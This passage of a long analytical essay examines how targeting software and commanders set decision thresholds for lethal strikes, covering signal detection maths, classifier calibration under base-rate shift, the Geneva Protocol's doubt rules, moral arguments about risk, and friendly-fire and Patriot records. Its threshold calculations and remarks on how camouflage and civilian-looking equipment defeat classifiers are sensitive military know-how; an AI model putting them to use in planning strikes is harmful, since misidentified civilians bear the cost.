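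An object exactly at the threshold has the required 91 percent probability of being a true target. Most recommended objects score above the threshold, so the average precision is higher, at 96 percent.

Even at the best threshold, the software reduces the total harm from missed targets and false alarms by only 3.4 percent compared with making no recommendations. At the midpoint threshold, the total harm is hundreds of times greater than with no recommendations. That threshold would be right only if missing one target were as bad as 999 false alarms.

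Commanders may not want to assign a weight to either error. Swets and colleagues mention the alternative of fixing the highest tolerable false-alarm rate and catching as many targets as possible within it. Allowing one expected false alarm in the whole search would put the threshold at 4.26 and produce about ten hits. This still implies a weighting, because 4.26 is the threshold that minimises expected harm when a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

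The best threshold changes considerably with the inputs. The first row below repeats the running example, and each of the others changes one input.

| d′ | Base rate | Cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss | Best threshold | Targets caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 4.57 | 5.8% | 96% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5.60 | 0.02% | 94% |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 4.30 | 38% | 98% |
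| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 4.34 | 74% | 99% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 3.80 | 21% | 97% |
| 3 | 1 in 2 | 10 | 2.27 | 77% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 5.34 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 3.80 | 21% | 75% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1/10 | 3.03 | 49% | 29% |

Better sensitivity helps most. Raising d′ from 3 to 4 multiplies the share of targets caught by more than six and slightly improves precision. A higher base rate also helps.

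In the last row a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the software should still miss half the targets. Swets and colleagues describe a similar conflict in the inspection of aircraft wings for cracks. A missed crack can kill a planeload of passengers, while a false alarm only grounds an aircraft, which is a reason to set a low threshold. But cracks are so rare that even fairly strict thresholds tend to produce an unworkable number of false alarms. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) conclude that in scientific inference generally, setting a threshold requires information about base rates as well as value judgements about the two kinds of error.

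The harm from an error also depends on what follows a recommendation. If the software only points a second camera at an object or flags the object for human review, a false alarm takes minutes of somebody's time, and a much lower threshold makes sense. The threshold of 4.57 is for recommendations that people are likely to act on.

### Calibration and a changed base rate

Setting a classifier's threshold at 0.91 works only if its output is the probability that the object is a target in the place where the software is running. The probability form of the rule looks easier to use because many classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, but that number is not necessarily this probability.

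A calibrated score is correct only for the mix of objects it was calibrated on. Suppose a developer calibrates the software on half targets and half non-targets. An object that scores 0.99 then has odds of 99 to 1 of being a target. In the region of the running example, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for the same object fall to 99 to 999, a probability of 9 percent.

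The general correction, from an old base rate b₁ to a new one b₂, is

new odds = old odds × [b₂ ÷ (1 − b₂)] ÷ [b₁ ÷ (1 − b₁)]

By this formula, a score from the balanced test has to reach 0.9999 before an object in the region is 91 percent likely to be a target. A planner who set the threshold at 0.91 on the uncorrected scores would recommend objects with as little as a 1 percent chance of being targets.

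Elkan proved an equivalent theorem. It assumes that only the base rate has changed, so targets and non-targets each look as they did before. This assumption would not have held for the Air Force software that had to find missiles from a new angle.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Software that gave every object a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding targets. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a weather forecaster who announces the long-run average every day. The paper also shows that calibration matters mainly near the threshold. If every object scoring above 0.91 has a more than 91 percent chance of being a target, and every object scoring below 0.91 has a lower chance, the decisions are right even if the scores are wrong elsewhere.

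An uncertain base rate widens the range of scores that must be accurate. If the region's base rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the right threshold on the balanced scores lies between 0.9990 and 0.99999. A developer would have to show that differences between scores in this range are reliable, but very few test objects will have such scores.

The usual calibration measures can also hide errors in the probabilities assigned to rare targets. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes confidence calibration, which concerns only the classifier's top-ranked label, from classwise calibration, which concerns each class separately. When nearly every object's top label is "not a target", confidence calibration can look excellent while the target probabilities are badly wrong.

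That paper belongs to a line of research on estimating a new base rate from unlabelled data. A simple method is to count how many objects the software recommends and work backwards from its known error rates. In the running example, which has only 100 true targets, chance alone would typically make this estimate wrong by about 90. If the actual false-alarm rate were 6.78 percent instead of 6.68 percent, the estimate would be off by another 115. Counting only objects with very high scores would reduce the chance error, but error rates are hardest to measure at those scores.

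### Tests of the correction

Most published tests of base-rate correction come from outside the military. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and changed how common each condition was in the test data. Calibration generally got worse as the mix moved further from the balanced development data, and thresholds tuned on that data no longer gave the best results.

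The researchers then recalibrated the networks using estimates of the new base rates, without any labelled images from the new setting. Calibration error stayed close to zero, even when the estimates were slightly wrong, and the average loss per decision fell by 25 percent. Developers rarely take this step. Of 53 recent papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

Adjusting a classifier's scores for the new base rate may not be enough to correct them. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) reports that an image classifier's probabilities were miscalibrated even before the mix of classes changed, so the researchers had to rescale the scores as well as adjust for the new mix.

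Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, found something similar in text classifiers that choose among options supplied by the user. They resampled labelled test sets to simulate moderate shifts in class frequencies. On average over 2,000 simulated shifts, the calibration error of one commercial model grew at most one percentage point more than that of a conventionally trained classifier. The model's calibration error before any shift was a bigger problem, and on one hate-speech dataset it was 28 percentage points. On that dataset, a correction that needed no labels reduced the error under shift by 1.8 points, and recalibration on labelled examples reduced it far more.

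These results support the correction, but the studies tested it under mild conditions. The most common class in the medical tests was at most ten times as frequent as the rarest, compared with 999 to 1 in the running example. Both studies also created the shift by resampling, so the objects within each class stayed the same. Labelled examples, which helped most in the text study, are hard to get in a war because somebody has to establish what each object was.

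### Where the model's assumptions fail

The threshold of 4.57 depends on the two curves having equal widths. Turner shows how to check this with made-up ratings from an observer. Counting only "definitely present" as a yes gives a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, for a d′ of 1.64. Adding "probably present" gives 75 and 25 percent, for a d′ of 1.35, and adding "probably not present" gives 90 and 55 percent, for a d′ of 1.16. If the widths were equal, all three d′ values would be the same. Their decline means that the target scores are more spread out than the non-target scores.

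Silk found this pattern in the Army data, where a model with equal spreads for targets and non-targets did not fit. The spread for targets was on average about twice the spread for non-targets, though it varied a lot between scenes. The ROC curves for different scenes could therefore cross, so no single number ranked them.

If target scores in the running example were twice as spread out, the best threshold would fall slightly, to 4.51, and the software would catch 22 percent of targets instead of 6 percent, because more targets would have extreme scores. Underestimating the spread of non-target scores does more harm. If those scores were just 10 percent more spread out than assumed, the best threshold would rise to 5.4 and the software would catch less than 1 percent of targets.

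The shape of the tails matters even more, and it is very hard to test. At a threshold of 4.57, the normal curve implies a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 410,000. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher would require testing about 1.2 million independent non-targets without a false alarm.

Without such a test, a different curve may fit just as well. Silk used the logistic curve, which resembles the normal curve but has thicker tails, because the algebra was simpler. Two logistic curves can reproduce the running example's test result exactly, with 93.32 percent of both targets and non-targets classified correctly. But under those curves, no score is more than 195 times as common among targets as among non-targets. The probability that an object is a target never exceeds 16 percent, so the software should recommend nothing. Thick tails in the non-targets'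 scores raise the threshold, possibly without limit.

The model also treats each score as separate evidence. Suppose two video frames of the same truck each score 3. If software multiplies the two likelihood ratios as if the frames were independent, the probability rises from 8 to 89 percent. But if the second frame only repeats the first, the probability is still 8 percent. The threshold should therefore be higher than the calculated one when looks repeat each other in this way. It can be lower where targets cluster, since an object parked beside a confirmed launcher has a better than 1 in 1,000 chance of being a target.

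An enemy who knows about the software will try to change the scores. If camouflage reduces d′ from 3 to 2, a force that keeps its threshold at 4.57 will catch 0.5 percent of targets, and precision will drop from 96 to 68 percent even though the false-alarm rate is unchanged. The cost rule then requires raising the threshold to 5.60, because a high score is now weaker evidence, even though lowering it would recover some of the lost hits.

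The enemy can also choose equipment that civilians use. Suppose all 100 targets are trucks of a model that ten civilians in the region also drive, and the software cannot tell them apart. Even an object with the highest score then has at most a 100 in 110 chance of being a target, or 91 percent, and the other non-targets reduce this slightly. Ten civilian trucks among 99,900 non-targets are therefore enough to keep the probability below the required level at every score. Decoys reduce the probability in the same way, but striking an empty decoy does much less harm than striking a civilian, so the threshold need not rise as far.

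Base rates can change during a campaign even if nothing else does. Successful strikes leave fewer targets among roughly the same number of civilian objects, so the threshold should rise. If the base rate fell to 1 in 10,000 and nobody adjusted the threshold, precision would drop to 70 percent. The right threshold at that base rate would be 5.34. Intelligence that narrows the search raises the base rate and can justify a lower threshold.

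## What each error costs and how much certainty the law asks for

A commander who strikes whenever the probability of a true target is at least 90 percent, and never below that, treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. A probability of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and the cost rule sets the required odds at the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Every threshold implies such a ratio, even if nobody chose it.

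| Lowest probability at which people strike | One false alarm counts as much as |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 of a miss |
| 50% | 1 miss |
| 90% | 9 misses |
| 95% | 19 misses |
| 99% | 99 misses |
| 99.9% | 999 misses |

The exchange rate rises steeply as the threshold nears 100 percent. Moving the threshold from 90 to 91 percent raises the rate from 9 to about 10, but moving it from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the rate from 99 to 999. If two officers both say they must be "very sure", and one means 95 percent and the other 99.9, their exchange rates differ by a factor of about 50.

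### A ship under attack and a man under surveillance

Suppose a warship's radar picks up something fast coming straight at the ship, and the captain has under a minute to decide whether to fire. If it is a missile and nobody fires, there is an even chance that it hits and kills 40 sailors, an expected loss of 20 lives. If it is a friendly jet, firing kills its crew of two. If only deaths count, a false alarm is a tenth as bad as a miss, and the captain should fire at any probability of a missile above 9 percent. If the choice is instead between a missile and an airliner with 180 people on board, the threshold rises to 90 percent.

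Suppose killing a civilian would be ten times as bad as letting an enemy commander go for good, and analysts are 95 percent sure that a man in a house is such a commander. If letting the commander go counts as 1 unit of harm, striking now has an expected harm of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and never striking has an expected harm of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so striking is better if those are the only two choices.

But the analysts can also watch the house for another day. Suppose a real commander has a 10 percent chance of slipping away in that time and, if the man is a civilian, the footage has an 80 percent chance of showing it. Waiting, and then striking unless the footage clears him, has an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.195, well under half the expected loss of striking now.

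More generally, let q be the chance of losing a true target by waiting and s the chance that the extra look exposes a false one. Striking now beats waiting only when

P ÷ (1 − P) > (s × C_FA) ÷ (q × C_M)

where C_FA and C_M are again the costs of the two errors. With these numbers the odds must be above 80 to 1, so the threshold for striking today is 98.8 percent, compared with 91 percent if waiting were impossible. The formula leaves out the cost of tying up a drone for a day, and it assumes that the extra look never clears a real commander. If he is about to order an attack, waiting costs more and the threshold falls. On the ship, waiting gives the captain almost no new information and gives the missile time to arrive.

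Many decisions fall between these two. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Maven software detected a vehicle some 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from work, but the US military rejected his claim. With troops so close, the commander had reason to think that overlooking a real threat, or waiting, would put them in danger. That danger is a reason to require less certainty before attacking, but it is not evidence about who was in the vehicle.

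### What the law requires

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which governs wars between states. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only military targets. Two further rules deal with uncertainty.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. If doubt remains, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" under Article 50, and Article 52 requires them to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not in military use.

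None of these articles defines how much doubt is too much. According to *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019), the diplomats who drafted the Protocol in the 1970s rejected amendments that would have specified when the protection ends, leaving the question unsettled. States and experts have since given different answers.

| Who | How much doubt rules out an attack |
|---|---|
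| Netherlands, Spain | Any doubt |
| United Kingdom, France | Substantial doubt, but without overriding a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation |
| ICRC | It depends on the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do |
| Expert manual on air and missile warfare | Enough to make a reasonable attacker hold back |

Taken literally, "any doubt" implies that a false alarm is infinitely worse than a miss. It would forbid nearly every attack, since identification is almost never completely certain. The ICRC's position is the closest to the cost rule.

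In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, legal scholar Adil Haque applies these readings to a September 2015 coalition airstrike that destroyed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul and killed four people. Intelligence reports had placed Islamic State fighters in a building next door. Drones had filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars, which the coalition took as a sign of "access control".

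Men also open gates at family homes, so this evidence should barely have changed the odds. In signal detection terms, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Haque also finds nothing in the coalition's report to suggest that more surveillance was impractical or that waiting would have had serious drawbacks. He concludes that the strike failed every plausible reading of the doubt rule, though he grants that parts of the report and the original intelligence remain secret. The coalition found the strike lawful.

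### The United States and the 2023 revision

The United States has not joined the Protocol, so these rules bind it only where they are also customary law, which applies to all states. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It required commanders to decide in good faith on the information available, and it ruled out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". Haque points out that a duty to assess the available information is weaker than a duty to find more. The 2015 manual did not discuss the verification rule.

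In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) reports the change, along with a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets.

Military lawyers disagreed about the revision. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, argue in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023) that it goes further than the Protocol, which protects people only in cases of doubt, because the manual's presumption applies from the start. Another practitioner complained in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (Articles of War) that lawyers must now tell commanders to presume a target is civilian but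 cannot say how much certainty overcomes that presumption. Michael Schmitt, in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War), thought the approach sensible and stressed that some doubt does not always prevent an attack.

The practitioner's complaint is fair, because a presumption sets the starting assumption but not how much evidence is needed to overcome it. When targets are as rare as in the running example, only very strong evidence makes an object likely to be one. If "indicates" in the manual means only that the information points towards a military objective, much weaker evidence would be enough.

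### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

US forces have also used verbal standards, set by policy, that can be stricter than the law. When operations began in Afghanistan and Iraq, ground troops needed "positive identification" before firing. Their rules defined this as a "reasonable certainty" that they were firing at a legitimate military target. Schmitt and Schauss dislike the term because "positive" suggests a fixed level of certainty, while they think the required level depends on the situation.

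In 2013 President Obama set a stricter standard for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. It required "near certainty" both that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. If near certainty meant 95 percent for each judgement, and the two were independent, both would be right in about 90 percent of strikes.

The government attached no number to either phrase, and there is little evidence of how officials applied them. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) observes that scholars had relied on descriptive trends in civilian casualties to debate the effect of the 2013 policy in Pakistan. Such trends cannot separate the effect of a stricter standard from that of fewer strikes or different targets. In Iraq, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes on the ground and found that one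 in five had killed civilians, over 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They attributed many of the deaths to flawed or outdated intelligence. Officials can sincerely report being certain and still be wrong far more often than they believe, which only a check after the strike can reveal.

A president can also relax a policy standard without any change in the law, as happened with strikes in Somalia.

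### The argument for a number

If the law allows some doubt but not too much, it may seem to imply an unwritten numerical threshold.

1. People who decide on attacks are never completely certain, and the law sometimes lets them attack anyway.
2. Beyond some point the doubt is too great, and the law forbids the attack.
3. Doubt comes in degrees, and probability measures them.
4. So for any given stakes there is a probability below which the law forbids an attack.
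5. If nobody states that probability, each commander will apply a different one, and nobody can check whether an analyst or a piece of software meets it.
6. The law should therefore be read as setting a number, at least for each kind of target and situation.

Few people dispute the first two premises. The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn partly supports the conclusion with a set of standards borrowed from US constitutional law, which Schmitt and Schauss summarise. Under his scheme, attacking enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional battle requires only reasonable suspicion. Attacking objects normally used by civilians requires probable cause, and attacking civilians who are taking part in the fighting requires a preponderance of the evidence, which usually means more likely than not. Attacking unconventional targets away from active hostilities requires something like clear and convincing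 proof. These standards are not expressed as percentages, but each is stricter than the one before.

Schmitt and Schauss reject fixed tiers and propose a formula. Let E be the value of the effect an attack is meant to have, H the value of the harm if the target turns out to be a civilian, P the probability that the identification is right, k the chance that the weapon kills, and n how closely the death is tied to the intended effect. An attack is justified when

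E × P × k × n > H × (1 − P) × k

For people, k is usually the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves

P ÷ (1 − P) > H ÷ (E × n)

This is the cost rule with the military value of the target in place of the harm from a miss. Suppose that killing an insurgent leader has an even chance of disrupting the group's command, so n is 0.5. If the disruption is worth as much as the harm of killing a civilian, the attack requires a 67 percent probability that the person targeted is the leader. The required probability rises to 95 percent if the disruption is worth a tenth as much, and falls to 17 percent if it is worth ten times as much.

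Schmitt and Schauss say their formula is a way of thinking and nobody should apply it mechanically. They leave the reasonable commander to judge how much certainty is enough, and accept that an attack cannot rest on speculation. Still, the last result means deliberately killing someone who is probably a civilian. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, considers this a fatal defect of any approach that only balances military against humanitarian considerations.

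Under Haque's alternative, a soldier may not attack a person without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, whatever the stakes. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on the harm each kind of error would cause. Mistaken killing gets extra weight, because killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone who may kill one. If three armed men threaten nobody at present, for example, a soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents before attacking them. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, reasonable confidence is enough, and if they seem about to attack many more, reasonable belief is enough. For the targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, Haque requires conclusive reason in all but rare cases.

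### Conduct, evidence and the value of lives

One objection to a numerical threshold is that the law judges people by what they did, which a probability does not record. An analyst who skipped an easy check has broken the verification rule even if she is 95 percent sure, while one who did everything feasible has complied with it even if he is only 90 percent sure. A defender of the threshold can answer that two rules apply in turn, first the duty to verify and then the limit on remaining doubt, but this means accepting that the threshold is not the whole of the law. The calculation about waiting also accounts for part of the objection, since the threshold for striking without another look is higher when that look would be easy and informative.

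A different problem for premise 3 is that evidence can be strong or weak at the same probability. Suppose nine of the ten men in a compound are fighters. Someone who picks one of the ten at random can be 90 percent sure he is a fighter without knowing anything about him in particular. An observer who has watched another man all week and seen him carry a rocket launcher may also be 90 percent sure. Many people would think it wrong to shoot the first man on that basis, even if they would accept shooting the second. Haque's floor reflects this by requiring both that the evidence clearly favour the conclusion that the person is a combatant and that there be enough reliable evidence to justify any belief at all.

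The defender can reply that thin evidence is evidence that another look would probably overturn, so a high value of s already accounts for it. That works when there is time to look. When there isn't, the calculation gives the same result for both men, and only a rule about the quality of evidence distinguishes them. This matters for software that scores people by their resemblance to a group, because a 90 percent score may reflect little about the individual. The ICRC says in the observations published with its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that relying on any single system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information.

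Some people object to any exchange rate between the errors because lives are not goods to trade. The usual reply is that any threshold for striking implies a rate, even if no one states it. A force willing to strike at 90 percent certainty accepts, at that level, one wrong killing for every nine right ones. The rate can also include moral differences between the errors. If killing people is three times as bad as failing to save them, the captain's threshold rises from 9 to 23 percent when the object may be a friendly jet, and from 90 to 96 percent when it may be an airliner.

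Philosophers who believe in strict moral constraints on killing disagree about how to apply them under uncertainty. One approach is to set a fixed standard like the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt", but Seth Lazar thinks this faces "insurmountable obstacles" (*In dubious battle*, 2018). He finds it much more promising to build the constraints into decision theory. In separate work, he argues that killing someone is a more serious wrong the more likely it was that the person was not liable to be killed. On that view, killing an innocent person is worse if the killer was 60 percent certain that the person was liable than if the killer was 95 percent certain.

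*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) criticises Haque from the other direction. It replaces his reasonable belief standard with a preponderance of the evidence, partly because it is hard to say what a soldier believes. It argues that once the evidence meets that standard, giving extra weight to killing counts the same consideration twice. It adds that soldiers have special duties to protect one another, which weakens the case for accepting more risk to comrades. But a preponderance implies an exchange rate of only one to one between wrongly killing a civilian and wrongly sparing a combatant, which is hard to defend when analysts could watch the suspect for another day.

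The argument for a numerical threshold therefore holds only in a weaker form. For fixed stakes and evidence of a given quality, consistent decisions imply a threshold, and stating it would let others check it. But the threshold changes with the stakes, and meeting it does not excuse anyone from looking further.

### One strike and a thousand

Suppose a commander judges that a single strike is justified against a suspect who is 90 percent likely to be a combatant. Another commander approves a programme of 1,000 strikes, each with the same 90 percent likelihood. About 100 of them will hit the wrong person. If the errors are independent, the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130, and at least one wrong target is more likely than not after seven strikes.

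Comparing expected costs gives the same answer for one strike as for a programme of 1,000, provided that each strike's harms and benefits stay the same. On average, one strike produces 0.1 false alarms and avoids 0.9 misses, so the programme produces 100 false alarms and avoids 900 misses.

A fixed limit on risk gives a different result. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers moral theories that absolutely prohibit certain acts, such as punishing an innocent person. A prohibition that applies whenever there is any risk of breaking it forbids nearly everything, and one that applies only at complete certainty has no practical effect. If the prohibition applies above some level of risk, two acts can each be permissible while doing both is not. With a limit of 10 percent, a strike with a 9 percent chance of killing a civilian is allowed, but two such strikes carry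 a 17 percent chance of killing at least one. Huemer's example is a criminal court, where each conviction may meet the standard of proof, yet anyone who sets up the court knows that it will punish some innocent people.

Many moral theories judge civilian deaths less harshly when they are foreseen but not intended. This distinction applies better to bystanders than to civilians mistaken for targets, because someone who strikes a misidentified civilian means to kill that person and is mistaken only about who the person is.

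Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used the adding-up problem to argue against moral thresholds, with the case of a skier who may be about to kill ten people deliberately by starting an avalanche. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer that the limit protects individuals. Each person can object to being killed on too little evidence, and that objection is no stronger when someone else faces a similar risk. The victims together do not make up a further person who could object to the total. On this view, 1,000 strikes at 90 percent certainty are as permissible as one.

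This reply works once the targets have been chosen, but a policy is adopted before anyone knows who they will be. Suppose 10,000 civilians live where the software might mistake them for combatants. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by mistake in a single strike, but a 1 in 100 chance over the whole programme. Each civilian has a much stronger objection to the programme than to the single strike, so even a view that Aboodi and colleagues would recognise as individualist can treat the two differently.

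The number of strikes also affects which precautions are feasible. Suppose an audit of the target list would take 500 hours of staff time and halve the error rate. For one strike, it would prevent 0.05 wrong killings on average, or one per 10,000 hours of work, and a commander might reasonably decline it. For 1,000 strikes, the same audit would prevent 50, or one per ten hours. If Article 57 requires every feasible precaution, planners of a large programme must take some that the planner of a single strike could skip.

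The results of earlier strikes also provide evidence about a programme's accuracy. If the 90 percent figure is right, 200 strikes should include about 20 wrong targets, and finding 40 would be very strong evidence that the figure is too high. Software errors may not be independent. If there is a one-in-ten chance that an entire list of 1,000 targets is out of date, and otherwise no chance of error, the average is still 100 wrong targets, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. Checking the first few strikes before approving the rest would show which.

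A programme can therefore meet a rule for single decisions in each of 1,000 decisions and still be one that no careful planner should have approved. Later strikes may also have less value because the most important targets are struck first. *Anton's Game* (Lazar, 2016) questions whether simple expected value is adequate when a decision repeats. Whoever approves the threshold for a targeting programme also has to approve the expected number of wrong targets, and the programme has to stop if the actual number exceeds it.

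### Who sets the exchange rate

Formally, commanders make the judgement, within limits that others set. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes rules of engagement as directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. These rules affect how much weight a mistaken strike gets relative to a missed target, but they don't state that weight. For example, US Africa Command separates defensive strikes, for forces in imminent danger, from deliberate ones, and each kind has its own approval process. The Hill reports that military lawyers must review the deliberate strikes.

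Lawyers and civilian-harm specialists can press for more certainty, so removing them can shift the rate even if the rules stay the same. Human Rights Watch says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams meant to limit harm to civilians. Rose and Allam (2026) report that US forces have killed hundreds of non-combatants since the Pentagon gutted its civilian-harm programme, though the timing alone doesn't show how many of them the programme would have saved. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a wider effort among military lawyers to prevent what they regard as undue legal limits on commanders in a large-scale war.

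Whoever sets a program's decision threshold also sets the relative weight of the two errors, often without meaning to. A program that gives each object the likelier of two labels is using a threshold of 50 percent, which weights the two errors equally. SKYNET's analysts set their test threshold to catch half the couriers, which implied a relative weight that does not appear in the slides. A vendor's default threshold can also set the weight if the buyer doesn't change it.

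The ICRC gives a hypothetical example of software that reports 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends artillery. Even if the 85 percent is accurate, following that advice makes sense only if a false alarm is less than 5.7 times as bad as a miss. The software cannot determine this, because it depends on who else might be in the vehicle, what the tank could do in the next hour, and whether anyone has time for another look. A commander who sees only the recommendation has accepted the relative weight that whoever configured the software gave to the two errors.

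## What the friendly-fire record shows

Armed forces investigate attacks on their own troops more thoroughly than most other targeting mistakes, so the friendly-fire record is probably the best public evidence of how identification fails in combat. Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent. A preliminary count for the 2003 invasion of Iraq attributed about 13 of 115 US combat deaths to friendly fire, or about 11 percent.

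### What a share of deaths measures

Friendly fire's share of deaths depends partly on how many people the enemy kills, so it is not an error rate. Enemy action caused the other 113 deaths in 1991. If the Iraqi army had killed 1,715 Americans instead, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 2 percent of the total, although US gunners would have been no better at telling friend from enemy. To calculate an error rate, somebody would have to count how often friendly units came into a gunner's sights and how often the gunner fired at them, and nobody keeps that count in ground combat.

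The 24 percent figure caused alarm partly because officers were used to a much lower one. In 1982 the US Army historian Charles Shrader reviewed 269 incidents, from the First World War to Vietnam, and estimated that friendly fire caused under 2 percent of casualties. He could count only recorded incidents, and a soldier hit by shell fragments in battle rarely knows who fired the shell. Studies that traced wounds to weapons found higher rates. Army doctors who examined casualties on the Pacific island of Bougainville in 1944 attributed about 12 percent of them to American weapons. Kenneth Steinweg, an Army physician, argued in 1995 that 10 to 15 percent was a realistic figure for US wars of the 20th century, and the Office of Technology Assessment also concluded that the traditional estimate was far too low.

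The critics have the better evidence, though it comes from a few campaigns, and close jungle fighting may not be typical. Friendly fire was also unusually easy to identify in 1991 because only coalition forces fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a radioactive trace in whatever they hit. The apparent rise from 2 to 24 percent therefore probably came partly from better detection and partly from how few Americans the Iraqis killed.

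The fall from 24 to 11 percent between the two Iraq wars is just as hard to interpret, because one incident can kill many people. Near Nasiriyah on 23 March 2003, US attack aircraft fired on a company of Marines who were also fighting Iraqi troops, and investigators could not determine which side had killed ten of the dead. Those ten are almost 9 percent of the 115 deaths used to calculate the invasion's friendly-fire share, so classifying them differently could nearly double that share or remove most of it.

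### Patriot in 2003

Air defence allows a better calculation because flights are counted. During the 30 days of major combat in 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas defended by Patriot batteries, which engaged all nine. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard.

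Two very different error rates follow from the same events.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the objects that Patriot engaged were friendly? | 2 ÷ 11 | 18% |
| What share of friendly flights did Patriot engage? | 2 ÷ 41,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |

Patriot's precision was 82 percent, so 18 percent of its engagements were mistakes. A Patriot operator deciding whether to fire needs that figure, while a pilot deciding whether to fly would want the false-alarm rate per flight. Bayes' rule connects the two rates through the base rate, which was about 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged all of them, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2 percent of engagements.

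The false-alarm rate is even lower if it is calculated per observation of an aircraft. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two errors in two million observations would be a rate of one in a million. For 99 percent of its engagements in that war to be correct, Patriot would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 450,000 flights.

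Both figures are uncertain because each is based on only two errors. If the errors were independent, two in 11 engagements would be compatible with a long-run share between 2 and 52 percent, and two in 41,000 flights with a long-run rate between 1 in 170,000 and 1 in 5,700.

Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in that war, not to shoot down aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A British board of inquiry found that the crew who fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their screen displayed a missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft did not answer an IFF query, most likely because its transponder had lost power. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types in use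 worldwide and were too broad for the threat Iraq posed.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. First, the encrypted IFF mode that US forces relied on "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, communication links between Patriot, radar aircraft and warships were missing, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Board found that planners tend to assume these systems share what they see. Third, Patriot's engagement process was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 nine missiles arrived over a month in which many friendly aircraft were flying.

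The Board recommended fixing the first two problems, adding safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. It also described a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the pilot took for an enemy missile site. Neither calculation above includes this incident, because the Patriot battery was the target.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) examines how crews came to trust the software. John Hawley, of the Army Research Laboratory, began the work after the general in charge of air defence training complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". His team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

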